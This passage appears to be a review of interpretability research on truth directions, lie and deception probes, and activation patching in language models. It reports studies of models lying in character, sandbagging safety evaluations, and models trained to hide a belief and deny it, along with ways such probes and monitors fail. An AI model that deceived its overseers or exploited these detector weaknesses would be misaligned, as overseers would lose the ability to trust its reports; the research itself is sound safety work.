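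They also considered whether the probes might detect likely text, which a language model presumably represents because its job is to predict words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model considers "France" the most probable country, though it makes the statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, likelihood therefore correlates with truth in opposite ways in ordinary and negated statements:

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and likelihood |
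|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.85 |
| Locations of cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their English meanings | 0.95 |
| Spanish words and their English meanings, negated | −0.89 |

As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text whose last token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the ordinary translations, where likely statements are nearly always true. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where likely statements tended to be false. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain why the truth probes succeeded on negated statements.

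Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions influence the model's output. They added each direction to the activations of false translations and recorded how much more the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". With $D$ as the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and computed the effect the same way. The table gives the results for difference-of-means directions.

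| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, ordinary and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text (control) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

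The truth directions clearly affect the output, but the control direction often does too. In both models, it made false statements look true about as well as some of the truth directions did. This may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 on the ordinary translations used as test statements, so the experiment could hardly separate their effects. Negated translations would have been a better test. The clearest difference is in the 70B model, where subtracting the control direction from true statements had an effect of only 0.27, compared with 0.89 to 1.03 for the other directions.

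A more accurate probe also doesn't necessarily find a direction with more effect on the model's output. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified translations more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13B model their direction had much less effect on the output, a result Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

### Comparing the probes with a text classifier

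Wording alone predicts truth poorly in most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but it predicts truth well in the number comparisons. Garg's text classifier reached 0.99 on "larger than" and 0.97 on "smaller than". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and the classifier only has to learn which number words usually come first in true statements. A probe trained and tested within one of these sets can therefore score only slightly higher than the text classifier.

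Such clues help little on a different subject. The table compares the classifier with the published difference-of-means probes when both are trained on some datasets and tested on another.

| Training data | Test data | Text classifier | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, ordinary and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
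| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Number comparisons and Spanish translations have almost no vocabulary in common, and the classifier is at chance, so the probes' 0.97 must come from something the model adds to the words. Likelihood could still explain this result, because likely translations are usually true. The negated translations are better evidence, because a probe for likely text would get most of them wrong, while the truth probes got 96% and 99% right.

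Probes trained on only one half of a pair did much worse. In the 13B model, the probe trained only on "larger than" statements got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong. A larger model didn't always help. Accuracy on negated statements about cities was 0.75 for the 13B model and 0.37 for the 70B model. Levinstein and Herrmann's negation problem therefore also affects linear probes on clean data, and training on opposites solves it here.

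### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failures with two directions. One separates true from false in every sentence. The other does so in ordinary sentences but points the opposite way in negated ones. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

$$h \approx m + t\,v_G + t\,s\,v_P,$$

where $m$ is an average activation, $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. $v_G$ is the general truth direction and $v_P$ is the one that depends on polarity, meaning on whether the statement is negated.

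Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives $2(v_G + v_P)$ for ordinary statements and $2(v_G - v_P)$ for negated ones. If $v_G$ and $v_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two differences is

$$\frac{\lVert v_G\rVert^2 - \lVert v_P\rVert^2}{\lVert v_G\rVert^2 + \lVert v_P\rVert^2}.$$

When $v_P$ is twice as long as $v_G$, the similarity is −0.6, and a probe trained on ordinary statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. When the lengths are equal, the similarity is 0 and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When $v_G$ is twice as long as $v_P$, the similarity is 0.6 and the probe works on both kinds of statement. Training on statements and their opposites helps because averaging the two differences cancels $v_P$ and leaves only $v_G$.

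Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma 7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their classifier, which accounts for the structure, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined how the two directions change from layer to layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at every layer on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. As in the ally and rival game, the probes had picked up something that reverses in the new examples, here the negated statements.

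The lengths of the two directions changed as the formula requires. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional structure is an intermediate stage in the model's computation of whether a statement is true, not a general property of truth directions. This also fits LLaMA-2-13B, where Marks and Tegmark had seen ordinary and negated statements about cities separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles later, and finally in the same direction.

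A researcher who tested only layer 7 with ordinary statements would have reported a nearly perfect truth probe, but the same probe would not have passed the negation test until a few layers later. This is a serious problem for any study that chooses a layer by how well true and false statements separate there, because the separation was already almost perfect at layer 4.

For statements that require several steps, such as "37 + 15 = 52" or the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, true and false separated only in later layers, and the directions changed more from one layer to the next. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and become unreliable when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. They also cite Bao and colleagues, who found in 2025 that truth directions carried over well to simple logical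 variations of a statement but less well to broad question-answering benchmarks.

### Truth in context

A statement can be true of a situation described in the surrounding text. "The children are wet" has no truth value by itself, but it is probably true if the earlier text says that four children are playing in water. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how probes respond to such context in Llama 2 and OLMo models. They compared each probe's output for a statement alone with its output when the statement followed a relevant premise, an unrelated premise or random characters.

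A probe that detects truth should respond to the relevant premise and ignore the rest. Schouten and colleagues therefore measured the error from an unrelated premise as

$$\left|\frac{p(\text{statement after unrelated premise}) - p(\text{statement alone})}{p(\text{statement after relevant premise}) - p(\text{statement alone})}\right|.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives a statement a score of 0.5 on its own, 0.8 after a relevant premise, and 0.65 after an unrelated one. The error is the unrelated premise's effect divided by the relevant premise's effect, which is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but premises that should have made no difference often changed their output too. Shifting a premise's activation along the direction also changed the probe's score for the statement that followed, which suggests that the model uses the direction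 to make inferences from earlier text.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" or "No". They subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one and summed the differences over all questions. This sum, called the margin, is positive when the probe ranks the answers correctly overall.

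Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, so the direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by the real facts, to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers. Adding rivals to the ally and rival game is the same remedy.

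The margin along the improved direction still changed for some questions during two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" This reversal also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues pasted in a conversation written by another model, and in most layers where the probe worked at all. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect if the prompt presented it as a story.

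The margin also reversed in the conversation about chakras, which contains plainly false claims. This matters because the correct answer to a question about qualia is debatable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to the role implied by the conversation. The direction would then represent what is true for the character the model is playing, much as the probes in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment sometimes predicted Alice's answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that role-play also causes problems when researchers use truth probes as lie detectors.

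### Which meaning of "truth" survived

There is good evidence that some models have a direction for whether a simple factual statement is correct, including when it contains "not". Probes trained only on statements about cities reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about translations, which neither the wording nor the likelihood of the text can explain. This evidence applies to suitable layers and to probes trained on both statements and their opposites. Many probes in early studies, and probes on early layers, detected something closer to association between words.

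A stronger reading is that the direction shows what the model itself considers true, whatever role it is playing. The results from the conversations about consciousness and chakras contradicted that reading. A monitor that relied on it could report that a model's claim is factual when the model is only playing a character who believes the claim.

It is still unclear whether the surviving direction represents truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, so educated people believe nearly every true statement in their data, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two. Separating them would require statements that most people get wrong but whose truth or falsity the model represents correctly. If the model had learned the misconception instead, a probe for truth and a probe for common belief would give the same result.

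## Directions said to represent deception

Deception is harder to label than truth. Anyone can check whether Baghdad is in China, but whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, and whether it is deceiving someone also depends on what it is trying to achieve. Researchers usually say a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

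Two claims about a deception probe need separate evidence: that it is a useful detector, and that its direction represents deception.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). The main probe uses contrast prompts, in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues later adopted these prompts. The probe applies logistic regression to the activation at each token and averages the scores over a response.

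Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a second probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. For a third, they used a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and took the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No". Based on their results, they used this difference with the opposite sign from the one the wording implies, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply represent an admission of deception.

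The main probe's training data contain no real deception, because the researchers supply the model's responses word for word. The probe still had AUROCs above 0.96 when tested on behavior such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. These results are good evidence that the probe can be useful, but weaker evidence about what its direction represents. The training labels record only which instruction the model received, so the direction could represent an intention to deceive, the topic of deception, or the task of playing a dishonest character, which is another case of aliasing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

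They also warned that the choice of threshold is unstable. In a replication reported in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector classifies whole responses by their average score. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, the original probe had caught 96% of deceptive responses in the role-play data. It caught 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration. The correction does not change the earlier AUROCs, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

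### Honest responses that the probes flag

If the probes detect an intention to deceive, they should not flag false statements that nobody means to be believed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, using the two trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts in which the model openly says something false or repeats someone else's lie. In one set, the model is an actor reciting the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." All the responses count as honest, so any flag is a false positive.

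| Task | Responses flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a lie | 87–100% with both probes |
| Paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie, speaking as an alien | Below 36% with both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the instruction probe |

These results are strong evidence that neither probe isolates an intention to deceive. It is less clear what the probes detect instead. A probe for false statements would also flag sarcasm and wrong answers. A probe for deceptive content should flag translations and paraphrases of lies as well as recitals, but the probes flagged translations and paraphrases much less often. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because in the published examples the model adds neutral remarks to the translated or paraphrased lie. The low rate for the alien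 may also be misleading, since the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and to play down certain information if necessary, then asked it whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. A probe trained with the default instructions flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained with instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. The researchers suspect that the default probe responds to answers that depart from what the role calls for. If so, it would flag the truth whenever the prompt calls for a lie.

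### How much depends on the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of factual statements, the layer and the selection of tokens to see which choices matter most. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%.

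They also wrote 16 pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Test data | AUROC, default instructions | AUROC, best specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, with pressure to lie | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
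| Pretending in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates what a user could expect, because it reports the best of 16 probes, chosen after seeing the test results. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged only 0.721. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues found best on half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes were not just luck. The probes' names were a less reliable guide to which would do best. On artificial data for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases.

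Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The small effect of the facts is weak evidence for this, because the same facts follow both instructions, so their effect would largely cancel out regardless of what the probe detected. The large effect of the instructions is inconclusive too, because a probe that detected the kind of situation an instruction describes would also depend on the instruction's wording, as Noël's directions for evaluation awareness did.

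Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In almost every dataset, therefore, some direction separates honest from deceptive responses. That direction may differ between datasets, and it may depend on a confound peculiar to its dataset.

### Both answers under one persona prompt

von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on false statements that models make in character. They used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts: five from the present, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter universe, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model how to answer. Three models answered 1,486 yes-no questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses.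 von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in character.

When each answer follows the prompt that produced it, every false answer comes after a persona prompt, so a probe can get a perfect score just by recognising those prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. For example, they put a conspiracy theorist's prompt before both the claim that the government faked the Moon landing and the assistant's statement that the landing was real.

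They added three tests, each of which sets the truth against a possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees many rounds of a quiz that gives points only for wrong answers. By the last round, a wrong answer has become more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
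- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer appears as "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A higher score means the probe more often ranks a true answer as more honest than a false one. The top three rows are the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
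|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| "Did you lie?", asked after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
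| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the true and false answers both followed the persona prompt, the instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. The scores seem to depend on whether the true answer or the false one fits the prompt. The model would not normally have given the true answer after the persona prompt, but that alone does not seem to explain the drop. Inserting the persona's answer after the assistant's prompt is just as unnatural, yet the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 in that case.

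On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below chance, including three not in the table. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards in other tests and scored 0.000 on persona belief. These results fit the Boeing example, where telling the truth meant departing from the role.

Compliance doesn't explain all the results, though. Cundy and Gleave's probe, trained on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt, had the lowest compliance score of any probe, 0.032. It still scored 0.901 when both answers came after the persona prompt, even though the true answer departs from the prompt there too. A probe's result on one confound test therefore poorly predicted its result with the personas.

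The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' repaired probe. They took a probe trained on true and false statements in a chat and added training questions where the system prompt orders a wrong answer. For example, the prompt orders the model to always say "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. Answers are labeled by the facts, so "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the order. Adding rival trials to the training data had worked in much the same way in Jayabahu's game. With both answers after the persona prompt, the score rose from 0.885 to 0.976.

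Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The persona result is more convincing, since the training data contained no personas. The probe scored lowest on two fictional characters, the wizard (0.892) and a citizen of the Federation in Star Trek (0.894).

Results for two Gemma models were less consistent. In Gemma 3 27B, the repaired probe scored 0.900 with both answers after the persona prompt, below the 0.934 of Cundy and Gleave's probe, and only 0.693 for the wizard. In Gemma 4 31B, it scored 0.988. The most worrying result in that model came from the "Did you lie?" probe, which scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with both answers after the persona prompt. There is probably at least one more confound that nobody has identified. The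 repaired probe could have a similar weakness that these tests don't detect.

### Whose beliefs make a statement a lie

It isn't obvious that a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts the default assistant's beliefs, meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user gets the same false information whether or not the model is in character.

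Gupta and colleagues label such cases the other way, counting the medieval peasant's mistakes as honest because they come from the limits of the character's knowledge. A perfect detector under one definition would therefore make many errors under the other. Both definitions are valid, but a monitor for misinformation probably needs the first, and a monitor for an intention to mislead needs something closer to Gupta and colleagues' definition.

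The default-belief definition also raises a problem from the research on truth, that of separating what a model believes from what is true. von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong, so in their data its belief always agrees with the facts. The repaired probe could therefore have scored 0.976 by detecting either one. The difference matters for a lie detector because repeating a sincere mistake isn't lying. Testing which one the probe detects would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

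### Deception without an instruction

Most of these probes learn from examples of a model deceiving on instruction, but a monitor would mainly need to catch deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a scenario, gave the model a fact and asked a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told it to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave it an incentive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

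Luikham measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on deceptive responses and its accuracy on honest responses. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.980 | 0.934 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better, but the 0.893 for probes trained on instructed deception is still high. Their transfer looked much worse when they also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. They then recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. The corresponding figures for probes trained on spontaneous deception were 92.5% and 77.1%.

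The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. They also affected behaviour. In the few spontaneous scenarios where the model had originally made something up, subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of responses honest and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions.

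This is fairly good evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception in this model share a component that influences its output. That component could involve playing a dishonest part rather than intending to deceive, because in both settings a system prompt places the model in an invented scenario. A direction can evidently change how often a model deceives without being a good way to detect deception. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was barely better than chance (0.530).

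### Models trained to hide a belief

Deception learned in training might look different again. To study it, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to behave in a particular way and deny it. One version acts as if the user is female. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked directly. Cooney and colleagues checked that it was lying by looking at its written reasoning, which mentions the belief in both cases.

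They compared detection on these models with detection on ordinary models that a prompt had told or encouraged to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

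By balanced accuracy, the instruction probe is almost useless on the trained models, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer three times out of four. Cooney and colleagues set the probe's threshold on ordinary chat, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy may come from a threshold that doesn't suit the trained models.

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the hidden belief about gender with a prompt alone, so training is probably not the main reason it failed. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in the same setting, so its decline on the trained models probably comes from training.

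A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this language model, because they kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The test may be harder for the probes when a model's reasoning doesn't reveal its belief, but nobody yet has a good way to label such cases.

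More encouragingly, across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. Whether this also holds for trained lies is unknown.

### What a detector has to do to be useful

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, in which case it doesn't matter if it detects something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims like "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with at least 95% probability". They think current methods fall far short of the strong hope, but the weak one remains plausible.

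A good AUROC is not enough even for the weak hope. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and that a probe catches 73.2% of them while flagging 1% of the rest. It finds about 73 deceptive responses and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. Such a probe could still be useful if a slower and better check follows, as in Google's system for detecting misuse, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a particular model is deceptive.

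The false alarms would also be more common in some uses than others. The rates that Gupta and colleagues found would make either of the probes they tested nearly unusable on traffic that is mostly fiction, sarcasm or role-play, but a company whose model only answers tax questions might hardly notice the problem. A probe's usefulness therefore has to be tested on the traffic it will monitor, while a claim that its direction represents deception should hold for both fiction and tax questions.

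### Why reliable labels are missing

Better probes and more confound tests would still need examples with correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have them for strategic deception. Their argument has the following steps:

1. The most serious risk comes from models that deceive strategically, because such models could also defeat ordinary behavioural tests.
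2. To find out whether a detector works on strategic deception, researchers need responses that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.
3. These labels depend on what the model believes and wants, so the text of a response is not enough to assign them.
4. In existing datasets, other beliefs and aims usually explain the responses just as well.
5. High scores on these datasets therefore don't show that a detector works on strategic deception.

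Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, for which Smith and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. Some apparent deception may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines to be let into the garden may have learned that whining works, without knowing what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to mislead her.

Other cases may be role-play. One prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its "ramrod straight" posture, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would send such prompts, it often guessed that the user was an AI safety researcher.

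A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, but with prompts from MASK, asking Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying.

This uncertainty is hard to remove because an observer usually infers a belief from an action and a known desire. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements. Smith and colleagues consider five ways to address the problem.

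| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Researchers still have to establish what it believes, and whether a role-played statement counts |
| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | A detector may learn to recognise only deception that the model has put into words |
| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers must check that the training changed the belief and not just the answers |
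| Study deception that arises by itself, for instance in agents that use tools | There are more possible explanations for each case, and strategic deception may be rare |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | They might, but without labelled examples nobody can confirm it |

Cooney and colleagues' trained models combine the second and third workarounds and are the best attempt so far at meeting the objection. The evidence of belief also extends beyond the training examples. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, Qwen 3.5 assumed the gender that matched its trained belief in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so their test contains only lies that another method can catch. Relying on written reasoning may also become harder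 as newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at solving problems without it.

Labels can also be wrong because of errors in the answer key. One dataset counts a model's wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest responses. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers marked wrong.

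Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might already work on strategic deception, but there is no good way to find out. Even a probe trained on perfect labels could fail, because different kinds of deception may have no internal feature in common. A chess program can often play the same tactical trick without any internal representation of it, since each move comes from a separate search through the possible continuations. If strategic deception arises in a similar way, a model could deceive people regularly and still have no direction that represents deception.

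## What activation patching shows depends on the contrast prompts

Unlike a probe's accuracy, a successful activation patch shows that an activation affects the model's output. It doesn't show which property of the activation matters, because the patch transfers every difference between the two runs that the activation contains. If a "deceptive" prompt also differs from an "honest" one in tone, role and required answer, any of these differences could have caused the patch's effect.

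### The patching score

Researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

A good model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A common metric is the logit difference, here the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". If, with invented numbers, this difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patching score is (1 − (−2))/(3 − (−2)), or 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Scores below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

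Patching only finds what differs between the two runs, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what it can reveal.

### Three corruptions of one sentence

To answer "Mary", the model has to identify which name occurs twice. It might track the repeated name itself (John) or its position (the second of the two names). The corruptions below, adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda, test different parts of this process.

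| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | The repeated name and its position | Activations that carry which person is repeated | Tell whether they carry the name or the position |
| When **John and Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | The repeated name, but not its position | Activations that carry the name | Find activations that carry only the position |
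| When Mary and John went to the store, **Alice** gave a drink to | Whether any name is repeated | Activations involved in noticing the repetition | Tell "a name is repeated" from "John is repeated" |

Isolating the position is harder. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" changes the position but keeps the repeated name. The right answer is still "Mary", so the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same logit difference, and calculating the patching score requires dividing by almost zero. A researcher could instead check which name the model answers with. If an activation carries only the position, copying it from the original sentence into this one should make the model wrongly answer "John".

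### Noise or another name

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its important tokens instead of replacing the tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they patched five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was hardly visible. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't exaggerate every effect.

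Zhang and Nanda also looked for important attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part. Wang and colleagues had already studied the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and identified three "name movers", which copy a name to the output, and four "S-inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found very different parts of this circuit depending on which names they replaced.

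| Names replaced | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John", with "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| "Mary" and the first "John", with two unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

A researcher who tried only one of these corruptions would miss much of the circuit. Adding noise to the second "John" also revealed a head that detects repeated names, which token replacement had missed.

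Noise may disrupt the mechanism under study, because such inputs were not in the model's training data. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a patching score of 1.04 after token replacement but 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever possible.

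### Choosing the metric

The choice of metric can also cause patching to miss a component. Two heads in the same circuit push the model away from the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the correct name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

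The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model in general. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so general damage can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they advise using several metrics and checking the two logits separately.

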